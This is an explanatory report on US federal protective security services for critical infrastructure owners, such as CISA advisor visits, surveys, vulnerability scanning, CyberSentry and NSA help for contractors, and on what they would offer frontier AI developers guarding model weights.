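# Government protective security services for US critical infrastructure owners, and what they would add for frontier AI developers

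## What critical infrastructure status means and who provides the services

The US federal government offers security help to companies that own critical infrastructure, meaning the power plants, hospitals, banks, communication networks and other systems the country depends on. Most of this help is free, and companies choose whether to take it. It includes visits from security advisers, scans of internet-facing computers for weaknesses, threat briefings, security clearances for staff, and technical help during an attack. The main provider is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the intelligence agencies and several other departments provide the rest, alongside industry-run bodies that share threat information among companies.

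Private companies own much of US critical infrastructure and are mainly responsible for protecting it. The government advises, warns and assists them, and in some industries a separate regulator sets binding rules. Frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no settled place in this system.

### The definition and the sectors

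In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so important that their failure or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economy, or the health or safety of its people (42 U.S.C. § 5195c).

The word "virtual" means the definition covers software and data as well as buildings. The test is what would happen if an asset stopped working. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a survey written for Congress, traces this emphasis to the period after the September 11 attacks, when officials worried most about terrorists destroying vital facilities. Theft fits the definition less well. If an intruder copies an AI company's most valuable files, the originals still work, so the case for a debilitating impact has to rest on what the thief does with the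 copy.

The definition doesn't list specific industries. Presidents have listed them by directive, and the current list has 16 sectors. Each has a sector risk management agency, the federal department or agency that leads the government's work with that sector. The assignments below are from the Congressional Research Service.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
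| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

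A lead agency convenes companies and officials, assesses the risks to its sector and helps write a plan for managing them. Congress set out these duties in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. CISA fills this role for the Department of Homeland Security in most of the department's sectors, and it coordinates the work across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

Lead agencies vary a good deal in how much they do for their sectors, and an industry that gains one may find it short of staff. In 2023, officials at these agencies told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that they had limited or no dedicated resources for the job. The auditors found that only the Environmental Protection Agency had procedures for tracking whether its efforts worked, according to the Congressional Research Service.

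### The 2024 memorandum and the position of AI

The current list of sectors is in National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden issued in April 2024 to replace a 2013 directive. Before he signed it, a council of senior officials considered adding new sectors, redrawing existing ones and moving subsectors between them. According to CISA's web page on the directive, *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, the council's 30 member departments and agencies reached consensus, and the 16 existing sectors stayed. Homeland Security had raised space and the bioeconomy as possible additions in a 2021 report to Congress, without formally recommending either, and neither became a sector.

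NSM-22 has been under review since March 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14239. The order gave the National Security Advisor 180 days to recommend revisions, rescissions or replacements. It also called for state and local governments to take on more of the work. A year later, the Congressional Research Service reported that the resulting policy documents were still not available. The White House announced a cybersecurity plan on November 25, 2026. EdexLive's wire report on the plan, *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, describes a reorganization of White House staff and a hiring drive, but no successor to NSM-22. The memorandum therefore appears to remain in force as of December 2026, though it could still be revised, rescinded or replaced.

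AI was not one of the 16 sectors in August 2026, according to CyberScoop's news report *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. There is less evidence from later in the year. The wire report on the November plan mentions no AI sector. The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes a December 2 government statement about hardening computer systems against AI-enabled attacks. The statement lists AI developers, cloud providers and chipmakers separately from "our critical infrastructure providers". That wording would be odd if AI had just become a sector, but a press statement is weak evidence about formal status. The government had probably not designated AI as a sector by December 2026.

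AI developers may already fall within the information technology sector, which includes software developers and service providers. On an ordinary reading, a company that builds AI models and sells access to them is both. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that he expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure eventually, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology.

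### Three layers of status

Calling a company "critical infrastructure" can mean that its industry is a critical infrastructure sector, that the company falls within such a sector, or that the government has put the company on a priority list. Each status comes about differently and has different effects on the services a company can expect.

The president decides which industries become critical infrastructure sectors. CISA has proposed a framework for judging candidates, and *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 advocacy report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies it to AI. To qualify, an industry must have assets that serve a common function, and their disruption must be debilitating on a national scale. Existing rules must also leave risks across the industry poorly managed, and the industry must stand to benefit from the coordination that sector status brings. Because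 of the last two conditions, a vital industry can fail to qualify, for example when regulators already manage its risks well and a new sector would add little.

Sector membership is much less formal. The Congressional Research Service describes the sectors as a framework for voluntary partnerships with "self-identified" owners and operators, meaning that a company decides it belongs and takes part. Homeland Security's April 2024 proposed rule on mandatory cyber incident reporting would likewise leave companies to work out which sector most closely matches their business. Because the rule would impose duties, it would also add size thresholds and sector-specific tests.

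The Congressional Research Service describes lists that the government uses to identify infrastructure, but none is a register of ordinary member companies that gives services to every company on it. Membership may be becoming somewhat more formal. Hayden told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI, the framework of government and industry councils that Homeland Security set up in July 2026, lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

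Priority lists exist, but they have had problems. Homeland Security's first national database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. The department's inspector general found that it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants and dams, and found no assurance that it included the truly critical assets. Entries were also inconsistent, with San Francisco listing its light rail system as one asset and New York listing subway stations individually.

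Congress responded in 2007 by requiring a separate classified list of assets whose loss would cause a national or regional catastrophe. States nominate most of the candidates, and since 2009 the department has judged them by likely deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and effects on national security. In May 2021 the list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the more critical of its two levels. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that CISA and other users found even this shorter list of little use, and some states had declined to send nominations.

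Earlier lists covered assets, but NSM-22 added a list of organizations. It requires CISA's director to identify systemically important entities, which are organizations that control infrastructure whose disruption could cause "nationally significant and cascading negative impacts". The memorandum directs agencies to use the list when they decide where to send information and other resources, but it leaves the method of selection to them. For a company that wants help quickly, being on this list should matter more than being in a designated sector, because sector status covers thousands of businesses and the government could never serve most of them at once.

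### Help on request

The law does not limit CISA's cyber services to organizations in designated critical infrastructure sectors, although much of the public discussion treats sector status as a requirement for federal services. CyberScoop, for example, reports that designation "unlocks" incident response, cybersecurity software and tailored threat intelligence, often free of charge.

Under section 659 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, the functions of CISA's operations center include providing technical assistance, risk management support and incident response "upon request" to "Federal and non-Federal entities". The second category covers any private company, whether or not it belongs to a critical infrastructure sector. The same section requires CISA to maintain teams that hunt for intruders and respond to incidents. These teams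 serve non-federal entities "including across all critical infrastructure sectors", and the word "including" does not limit them to those sectors.

Some provisions are narrower. Section 659's language on continuous monitoring of a company's systems refers to critical infrastructure entities that run industrial control systems (the computers that operate physical machinery) in support of what CISA calls national critical functions. A neighboring section of the U.S. Code, *Enhancement of Federal and non-Federal cybersecurity*, directs CISA to give threat warnings and crisis support on request to private owners of "critical information systems". Section 659 concerns only cybersecurity, so it does not determine who may receive advice on fences, guards and cameras.

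Section 659 leaves all assistance to the "sole and unreviewable discretion" of CISA's director, so CISA has no duty to help, and helping one company does not entitle any other to the same help. The section also requires CISA, as far as practicable, to set priorities by level of risk. A frontier AI developer can therefore ask for most cyber services today without any designation, but it cannot insist on them and may have to wait behind companies whose failure would do more harm.

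A more modest version of the claim that designation unlocks these services is more plausible. CyberScoop also reports that designation affects how agencies prioritize their limited resources. If so, designation mainly affects a company's priority for these services, since the law already lets the company request them.

### Four questions to ask of every service

General statements about "access" to federal protection run several matters together. It is more useful to put the same four questions to each service:

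- **Who is eligible?** This is a matter of law and program rules. For some services any US organization qualifies, while others require membership of a sector, a government contract or a sponsor.
- **Who must ask?** Most help begins with a request from the company. In other cases an agency makes the first move, for example when it learns of a threat to a particular firm.
- **Who is served first?** Agencies ration advisers, assessments and response teams by risk, by formal priority lists, or sometimes just by who has a working relationship with the local office.
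- **What is delivered?** A service may exist on paper and still arrive late, or in a form too general to use.

The last question depends on CISA's capacity, which has been unstable. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that the agency lost about a third of its workforce before it began to rehire in 2026. DiMolfetta's *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026) reported in October that the agency had also announced a yearlong review of its capabilities.

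Evidence about results was scarce even before the cuts. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office told Congress that the Department of Homeland Security did not systematically collect data on why companies accepted or declined its security surveys, or on whether they improved their security afterwards. Counts of visits or briefings are therefore weak evidence of how much safer companies became.

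### What a frontier AI developer needs to protect

The most distinctive asset of a frontier AI developer is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is campaigning for designation and so has reason to stress the danger, cites a 2024 study by RAND, a research institute, that identified 38 ways to steal weights. Research secrets, such as training methods and unpublished results, could help a rival build a comparable model without the weights. Staff need protection because they have access to both the weights and the secrets, and an adversary can recruit, bribe or threaten them. Data centers are exposed to intrusion, sabotage and loss of power, and Iran's attack on Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in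 March 2026 showed that a state may also strike them by force. The most capable adversaries are foreign governments, which may want to steal a model or disable the services that depend on it, but criminals, competitors and disloyal employees can also do serious damage. These targets need different kinds of protection, since scanning websites for outdated software does not help an engineer under pressure from a foreign intelligence service, and a guard at a data center gate will not stop someone from copying the weights remotely.

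## Security advisers and on-site assessments

CISA's field staff are often the first federal officials a company deals with when it looks for security help. Protective security advisors give advice on buildings, guards and emergency plans, and cybersecurity advisors give advice on computer networks. They work out of the agency's 10 regional offices, and companies don't have to follow their recommendations.

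### The first visit

A company can start by contacting its regional office through CISA's website, and CISA says an adviser will guide it to suitable services. Advisers also approach companies themselves. According to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), protective security advisors worked from the government's two-level list of high-priority assets. They were to offer visits to assets on the more critical level first, then to those on the second, and then to other important sites, such as those a state had put forward or a high-priority site relied on.

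CISA calls the first meeting an assist visit. According to CISA's *Assist Visits*, the advisor explains why the facility matters, where it fits in its sector and which federal services it can use. The visit is more an introduction than an inspection, and a security survey often follows. Cybersecurity advisors have their own version, the cyber protective visit, which CISA describes as a chance to learn what the organization needs and whether it wants more help, such as remote scanning of its internet-facing computers.

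CISA aims these programs at critical infrastructure. *Cybersecurity Advisors* (2019), for example, offers free help to public and private infrastructure owners. In practice, organizations can qualify easily because sector membership is largely self-declared. CISA considers one short survey, Security Assessment at First Entry, suitable even for county fairgrounds and for houses of worship that open only at weekends. It is therefore unlikely to turn away an AI company just because AI is not a designated critical infrastructure sector.

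The number of advisers is a more serious limit. GAO counted 88 protective security advisor positions across the 50 states and Puerto Rico in July 2011. CISA does not appear to publish a current total. In fiscal years 2009 to 2011, DHS carried out 2,195 security surveys and 655 longer vulnerability assessments. That is roughly 730 surveys a year, or about eight per advisor position.

Many of these visits went to sites outside the priority list. The official in charge wanted half of all surveys and assessments to cover high-priority assets, but he had not put that goal in writing. When GAO compared the department's records, it could match only 11 percent of the surveys to assets on the list. DHS staff matched the records by hand and got 32 percent, which still left about two-thirds of surveys at lower-priority sites. A company without priority status therefore had a fair chance of getting a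 visit in those years, though this is weak evidence of its chances with today's smaller staff.

### The Infrastructure Survey Tool

The survey that usually follows an assist visit is the Infrastructure Survey Tool, a web-based questionnaire that the advisor fills in with the facility's own staff. It takes between half a day and a full day. When GAO examined it, the survey covered more than 1,500 variables under six headings:

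- physical security, such as fences, gates, parking, lighting and access control
- the guard force
- security management
- information sharing
- protective measures
- dependencies, meaning the outside services that the site needs to keep running

The advisor sent the answers to Argonne National Laboratory, a federal research center, which converted them into scores from 0 (low protection) to 100 (high protection). Experts had weighted the variables by how much each contributes to a site's protection. The owner received an interactive dashboard showing the site's scores next to the lowest, average and highest scores of similar sites that had taken the survey.

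GAO reproduced a sample dashboard for a facility that scored 44 overall, the average for its sector. The facility scored above average on physical security (38 against 30) and well below average on its guard force (48 against 70). An owner could enter a possible improvement, such as a new fence, and see how much the score would rise.

This makes the survey useful for showing an owner where a site lags behind its peers. It is less useful for judging whether the site could stop a capable attacker, because an average site in a poorly protected industry is still poorly protected. The overall score also combines very different measures, so good fences can partly offset weak management in the score.

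The owner gets a written report as well. In 2012 the survey came without recommendations, and owners who wanted them needed the longer vulnerability assessment, which took up to three days and had two National Guard members on the team. One such assessment suggested more cameras, barriers against fast-moving vehicles and better training for guards. DHS later added advice to the survey. DHS's *Assist Visits and the Infrastructure Survey Tool* (2018) mentions recommendations for fixing the weaknesses an advisor finds, and CISA's *Infrastructure Survey Tool* (2023) calls them options. The survey data can also qualify for legal protection against disclosure.

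### Exercises and training

Advisers can also arrange exercises. The simplest is a tabletop exercise, in which managers talk through an invented emergency and look for gaps in their plans. CISA (2025), a briefing by two of the agency's advisers, lists templates for tabletop exercises and help with planning and running exercises up to full scale. A frontier AI developer could ask for a scenario based on its own risks, such as the discovery that an employee has been copying model files.

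The briefing also lists training on active shooters, homemade bombs, vehicle attacks, insider threats and calming hostile people, as well as advice on personal security. Much of this addresses basic gaps. The common weaknesses the briefing identifies include having no security manager, no written emergency plans, no procedures for suspicious packages and no background checks on employees. A large AI company has probably dealt with most of these already, though a fast-growing one may have new offices that don't yet have written plans.

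The bomb-related training may not last. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes no money for CISA's bombing prevention work, according to AFCEA, an association for defense and communications professionals. The official justification is that state and local governments can do the work.

### Whether owners act on the advice

The best figures on whether sites improve their security after a survey are more than a decade old. Between January and September 2011, advisors went back to 610 sites that had taken the survey. GAO reported that 126 of them (21 percent) had completed a security improvement, and that 102, about one in six of the 610, credited the survey. Improvements were planned or under way at 250 sites, but DHS had not recorded whether the survey had prompted them. When DHS repeated the exercise with data from 2012, 26 percent of survey participants and 23 percent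 of assessment participants reported a completed improvement, according to GAO.

These numbers may understate the effect of visits, because advisors were supposed to follow up 180 days after a survey, and six of the ten site representatives GAO interviewed said that was long enough for only the most basic changes. The numbers may also overstate the effect, because owners reported their own progress and nobody compared them with similar owners who had never had a visit. A company that invites an advisor may already be planning to spend more on security. The figures therefore suggest only that visits lead some owners to make changes they might not have made otherwise.

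Cost seems to be a large part of the explanation. One site representative told GAO that security was among management's top concerns "until budget time". GAO's *Federal Facilities* (2023) notes that federal agencies also leave many DHS recommendations for their own buildings undone, citing cost or feasibility. A survey can help by giving a security manager an outside opinion to show executives. Of the eight sites in GAO's interviews that had received their results, six had used them to support proposals for improvements.

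The same audit found that results often arrived late. In fiscal year 2011, DHS missed its 30-day target for 60 percent of surveys and its 60-day target for 84 percent of vulnerability assessments. One site had heard nothing 10 months after its survey, and its representative did not know that any results were due. After DHS began delivering results online in 2013, the number of overdue deliveries fell to zero by September 2014.

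Some owners refuse the survey. Advisors told GAO that the two most common reasons were that the site already answered to another regulator and that the owner doubted DHS would keep the information safe. Other owners worried that a written list of weaknesses could make them liable after an attack. A frontier AI developer has less reason to raise the first objection but could easily share the second, because a detailed account of how it guards its offices would be valuable to anyone trying to break in.

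### Six cyber assessments retired in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, CISA's regional staff also offered organizations six free cybersecurity assessments. For each, an adviser interviewed the organization's staff and used a free program, the Cyber Security Evaluation Tool, to produce a report with recommendations. The descriptions below come mainly from the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, which first reported that CISA was ending the assessments.

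| Assessment | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Review | Whether the organization could keep providing its services during a crisis |
| Cyber Resilience Essentials survey | Probably the basics of the same subject, judging by the name; Cybersecurity Dive does not describe it |
| Ransomware Readiness Assessment | Whether it could contain an infection by ransomware (software that locks up data until the victim pays) and keep operating |
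| Incident Management Review | How well it could detect, analyze and contain intrusions |
| External Dependencies Management Assessment | How it managed risks from suppliers |
| Cyber Infrastructure Survey | Whether it had the right security controls in place |

The Cyber Infrastructure Survey was the nearest equivalent to the physical survey. The ISAO Standards Organization's *DHS Cyber Infrastructure Survey Tool (C-IST)* describes an interview covering more than 80 controls under five topics. Participants then received a dashboard comparing them with their peers, according to CISA's *Cyber Infrastructure Survey*.

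On August 25, 2026, the head of CISA's field division told staff to stop performing all six assessments, an anonymous source told Cybersecurity Dive. The agency confirmed the decision. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, called them "legacy questionnaire assessments" and said retiring them would reduce redundancy. CISA now directs organizations to its Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a list of priority security practices with a questionnaire attached. Butera said the goals had the same objectives as the old assessments and would give the agency better data for national comparisons.

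Critics replied that the goals serve a different purpose. Jeff Greene, a former head of CISA's Cybersecurity Division, said that the old assessments measured an organization's current security, while the goals help it decide what to work on, and that the two should be used together. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, doubted that anyone else would offer a similar service at a price these organizations could afford. The anonymous source also gave an internal reason, saying that the division that maintained the software and processed the data no longer wanted to do that work.

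A questionnaire probably can't replace a conversation with an adviser, as critics argue, but nobody knows how much protection the country has lost. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone, a security executive, who called the timing bad but conceded that there is no public data on how many operators used the assessments or what they gained. He also said that older versions of the software remain online with all six assessments, so an organization can still run them without an adviser. The loss falls hardest on small water utilities and rural hospitals, whereas a frontier AI developer can hire consultants for more demanding assessments than these six.

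### Staff and money

CISA ended the assessments after a year and a half of staff losses. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* reports that about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of the workforce, resigned or went on administrative leave in the first half of 2025. Most of the departures were voluntary buyouts, so CISA did not choose which skills it lost. Fourteen senior leaders left, including heads of regional divisions.

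Congress then deadlocked over immigration enforcement, and DHS went without its annual appropriation from February 14 to April 30, 2026, a record according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that the department had lost about 8 percent of its workforce through the government shutdowns. It is unclear how many adviser visits the funding gap prevented, but Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) reports that it delayed CISA's work on the cyber incident reporting rule.

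On April 3, during the shutdown, the administration sent Congress a fiscal year 2027 budget request that would end about $700 million worth of CISA programs. Transfers and increases elsewhere would reduce the net cut to about $360 million according to Nextgov, or $386 million according to Cybersecurity Dive. The request would remove 867 positions and leave 2,865. That total includes staff who would move to CISA from the DHS office that deals with weapons of mass destruction, so the loss to CISA's existing work would be larger than these figures suggest.

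The request would cut $42 million and 71 field advisers from regional operations. It would also close the division that manages relations with companies and other partners, but expand the team that supports the sectors CISA leads. It would add 53 cybersecurity state coordinators, who act as CISA's main contacts with state governments, and 50 of these posts would be junior. Overall, these changes would move CISA's field staff away from advising individual companies and toward working through the states.

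These changes need Congress's approval. A year earlier, the White House had asked for a cut of about $490 million, and lawmakers made it much smaller. The comparisons are also rough. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) notes that officials drew up the 2027 request before Congress had settled the 2026 budget, so they measured their changes against a temporary funding level.

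The administration has been hiring while proposing cuts. In June 2026, Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* reported a plan to fill 329 "mission-critical" jobs, with about 180 tentative offers due by the end of that month. Mullin had said that CISA needed roughly 600 new employees in total. The agency can hire despite the proposed cuts because the budget counts positions, many of which were empty. The request would abolish 301 vacant posts, and a ceiling of 2,865 would still leave room for several hundred recruits. By late August, according to Calderone, it was unclear how many of the new hires had started work.

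There is little evidence about how the losses have affected services. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise 'serious concerns'* reports that five Democratic lawmakers have asked GAO to find out, and to examine how many CISA staff remain and where in the country they work. Location matters because the service depends on local advisers, and a national total doesn't show whether a region has hardly any.

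CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has responded to the shortage with "ruthless prioritization". He told reporters that he cares more about particular functions than about whole companies. For example, he said a bank's system for bulk payments matters more than one of its branches. If advisers follow this principle, a frontier AI developer would rank highly when a hospital network or a power company depended on its models to keep running. Protecting its model weights from theft might rank lower, because theft would not interrupt such a function.

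CISA's October 2026 strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, commits the agency to equipping its advisers and building capacity in all 10 regional offices so that they can mobilize faster, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. CISA is to begin reviewing its core services within 60 days, present an implementation plan within 180 days (by spring 2027), and publish a progress report within a year. ExecutiveGov mentions no target for the number of advisers or visits. Until CISA sets one, companies have little reason to expect more visits. The pending budget request would still cut 71 of the people who make them.

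### A visit to a frontier AI developer

If a frontier AI developer invited a protective security advisor to its headquarters and to a data center where it trains models, the survey of the headquarters would cover the entrances, parking, cameras, alarms, lighting and guards. The advisor would also ask who is in charge of security and whether the company has written plans for an armed attack or a suspicious package, checks employees' backgrounds and is in touch with the local police. Some of this would be useful to a company whose staff receive threats.

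The data center would get the same treatment, with more attention to vehicle barriers, the perimeter and the outside services it needs, such as electricity, cooling water and network connections. CISA (2024) lists a separate Dependency Survey Tool for these outside services. But CISA carries out surveys with a facility's owner or operator, and AI developers often rent computing capacity from cloud companies. The cloud company would then probably have to agree to the visit, and it might not want to share the full results with its customer.

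The visit would reveal much less about the safety of the model weights, since fences and guards don't stop someone with network access from copying them. The survey has a section on cyber vulnerability, but according to CISA's 2025 briefing, it is one of the sections for which owners get no comparison with similar sites. The gap dates back to at least 2014, when GAO analyzed 10 of the department's assessment tools and found that they consistently covered perimeter security but not cybersecurity.

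To judge how safe the weights are, an assessor would need to know how many employees can read them, whether one person can copy them without a colleague's approval, and whether anyone would notice a very large file leaving the network. Nothing in CISA's descriptions of the survey suggests that it covers these points. A developer could earn above-average scores at both sites even if a single engineer could copy the weights from a desk inside the building.

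Insider threats are hard to assess for a similar reason. A background check at hiring will not identify an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service recruits or threatens two years later. CISA's insider-threat training can usefully teach managers to notice and report worrying behavior, but an adviser who visits for a day cannot know whether a foreign government is interested in a particular employee. If anyone in the government has that information, it is more likely to be the FBI.

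A cybersecurity advisor could fill some of these gaps by asking about access controls and monitoring. Since August 2026, though, advisors have had only the performance goals and their questionnaire in place of the retired interviews. A penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a network with the owner's permission, would come closer to testing whether an outsider could reach the weights. CISA also offers these, but the 2027 budget request would cut them by about 60 percent, or up to 240 tests. That implies around 400 tests nationwide now, so a developer that wants regular tests will probably have to pay a private firm.

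## Vulnerability scanning and network monitoring

CISA can also check a company's computers remotely. Its vulnerability scanning service probes the company's internet-connected machines and reports weaknesses that an attacker could find in the same way. The scans are mostly automated, so CISA can scan many more organizations than it can visit. It has far less capacity for services that need human testers or sensors inside a network.

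### How the scanning works

A company enrolls by email, receives a briefing, and then returns signed documents and a list of the internet addresses it wants scanned, according to an undated CISA fact sheet. CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services* says scanning typically begins within three business days of sign-up and the first report follows within two weeks. The service is free to US governments at every level and to "public and private sector critical infrastructure organizations". Because companies mostly decide for themselves whether they belong to a critical infrastructure sector, an AI developer could probably enroll as an information technology company.

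In each scan, CISA first identifies which of the submitted addresses have an active machine behind them. It then checks those machines for known flaws and unsafe settings. CISA calls these checks non-intrusive, meaning they look for weaknesses without exploiting them. The worst problem on a machine determines how soon CISA scans it again.

| Most severe flaw found | Time until the next scan |
|---|---|
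| Critical | 12 hours |
| High | 24 hours |
| Medium | 4 days |
| Low | 6 days |
| None | 7 days |

The owner gets a weekly summary with detailed findings and advice on fixing them. Valerie Smith, who used the service at a New York state college, told colleagues at other colleges that it was "essentially just Nessus", a widely used commercial scanner, plus a good weekly report. Her 2021 message, *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency(CISA) Cyber Hygiene scan services*, also mentions an annual report that let her college compare itself with the rest of higher education.

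CISA scans only the addresses a company lists, so it would miss a machine the company forgot to include. The service covers public, static IPv4 addresses, meaning addresses in the older and more common internet numbering system that stay with the same owner. It would therefore probably miss many cloud servers, which often change addresses as engineers start and stop them.

CISA sends urgent alerts, separate from the weekly report, about risky exposed services and about flaws on its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, which records software flaws that attackers are known to have used. The list had more than 1,600 entries by July 2026, according to industry comment in Muncaster (2026), *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. Old flaws remain dangerous while some owners leave them unfixed. On June 1, 2026, for example, CISA added a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic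 Server that had carried a public identification number since 2024.

Each entry on the list has come with a repair deadline. In alerts from June 2026, reproduced in Cal Poly's *US CERT Current Activity*, CISA says the deadlines bind only civilian federal agencies and "strongly urges" everyone else to fix the listed flaws promptly. Enrolling in scanning does not oblige a private company to repair anything.

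### Enrollment and results

A January 2025 CISA report covered 7,791 critical infrastructure organizations enrolled in the service between August 2022 and August 2024. According to an archived CISA page, almost 1,000 election bodies received the service's weekly reports, and election bodies had received just over 700 cyber assessments since January 2023.

CISA says that organizations typically reduce their "risk and exposure" by 40 percent within 12 months, and that most improve within 90 days. It does not explain how it calculated the 40 percent figure, which could refer to the number of open flaws, their severity or the number of exposed machines. Any of these can fall while another rises. The figure also does not directly measure how quickly enrollees fix a flaw once they know of it.

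As with the physical surveys, self-selection could explain much of the improvement, since an organization that signs up may have been about to clean up its network anyway. New enrollees also start with a backlog that includes easy repairs, so the first year should show more improvement than later ones. To isolate the effect of scanning, CISA would need to compare enrollees with similar organizations that were still waiting to join.

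Federal agencies don't provide that comparison, because they are both scanned and ordered to fix what the scans find. CISA's *BOD 19-02*, a 2019 directive, says an earlier directive helped drive progress by requiring specific repairs and starting ongoing monitoring and reporting through CISA's scanning service. The 2019 directive gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. Faster repairs at agencies are therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond to a weekly report it can ignore.

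Still, scanning can plausibly help modestly. Smith wrote that being able to tell colleagues "DHS says this is a critical vulnerability" made them act a little faster. That is one user's impression, but site managers used their physical surveys in much the same way.

CISA's staff losses should also affect scanning less than most other services. CISA's *Free Cybersecurity Services and Tools* describes scanning as mostly automated, with little direct interaction. But the agency still needs experienced people to judge which flaws matter, and it is losing some of them. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the tracking of software flaws, planned to start a new job in November. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 would also cut $15.2 million from the part of CISA that handles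 vulnerability management, threat hunting and capacity building.

### Web application scans and penetration tests

Companies can add web application scanning, which examines public websites and online services more closely. It checks for the OWASP Top Ten, a security nonprofit's list of the most serious risks in web software, such as pages that let a user see another customer's data. Companies get a detailed report every month and can ask for extra ones. The scanning could find a mistake in an AI developer's customer login page. CISA's description does not include tests of whether someone can trick the AI model behind that page into misbehaving.

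Both kinds of scan list weaknesses separately, whereas penetration testers try to combine them. They might use a guessed password to reach an office computer, find an administrator's credentials on it and then log in to a more sensitive server. A scanner could find nothing wrong with any of these machines, because the testers would be logging in with valid passwords. Misuse of valid accounts was the most common successful technique in the assessments CISA analyzed for fiscal year 2023.

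Penetration tests take skilled people, so CISA has to ration them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 2027 budget request would cut $19.3 million from the team that performs them, resulting in up to 240 fewer tests. A developer with its own testers and a budget for outside ones would have a weak claim to one of the remaining tests, unless CISA decided that the developer's failure would do exceptional harm.

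### CyberSentry

Through its CyberSentry program, CISA also manages sensors that look for signs of intrusion inside the networks of participating critical infrastructure operators. These sensors can reveal an attacker who is already inside, in addition to the possible ways in that an outside scan shows. CISA can also draw on classified intelligence about particular attackers when it advises participants.

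Few companies qualify for CyberSentry. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2021 for companies that run industrial control systems supporting national critical functions, which are activities the whole country relies on, such as generating electricity. The owner has to consent, and CISA chooses partners whose control systems matter regionally or nationally, as far as its resources allow.

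A frontier AI developer might meet the first condition if it runs its own data center, because industrial control systems manage the cooling and power. The developer would also have to persuade CISA that those systems support a national critical function. If the developer rents space, the data center's operator would have to take part instead. A sensor on the cooling network would not detect someone copying model weights from a research server. Making AI a critical infrastructure sector would not change the legal test, which concerns the kind of equipment a company runs, but it might strengthen the argument that the equipment is nationally important.

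CyberSentry may soon shrink, because the 2027 budget request would cut its funding by 75 percent. CISA still calls it "a key capability" and says better technology allows it to spend less. That may be true of sensors already in place, but a cut this deep would leave little money for new participants. The request would also cut 55 percent from the system that brings together threat data from across the agency.

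### Tracing the owners of exposed devices

CISA sometimes finds a vulnerable device on the internet and can't tell who owns it. The address may lead only to an internet provider, which knows the customer's name but usually won't share it voluntarily. Congress addressed this in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which gave CISA an administrative subpoena power under section 659 of title 6, the section that also governs its technical help.

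The subpoena typically asks the internet provider for basic customer details, such as a name and address. CISA must notify the owner within seven days of receiving those details and make clear that the owner need not respond. The power therefore lets CISA warn the owner but not order a repair.

CISA can use the power only if it has reason to believe that the flaw relates to critical infrastructure and affects a type of device commonly used for industrial, commercial, scientific or governmental work connected with that infrastructure. The law excludes personal devices such as phones and home routers. The owner doesn't have to be designated as critical infrastructure, appear on any list or consider itself part of a sector. CISA could hardly require that, because it does not yet know who the owner is.

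For a frontier AI developer, CISA's subpoena power matters mainly for systems whose owners are hard to identify. CISA can easily work out who owns a server registered to a well-known company, but it might need a subpoena to identify the owner of a badly configured device in a rented building, or of a test server that records show only as belonging to a cloud provider.

### National Security Agency services for defense contractors

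The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, runs a separate set of free services for defense contractors. A company qualifies if it has a Defense Department contract or subcontract, or if it has access to the department's non-public information. A developer that sells its models to the Pentagon can therefore apply, even though AI is not a designated critical infrastructure sector. If the president designated AI as one, developers that meet neither condition would still be ineligible.

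One of NSA's services, attack surface management, overlaps with CISA's scanning. NSA identifies the contractor's internet-facing machines, checks them for flaws and ranks the repairs by urgency.

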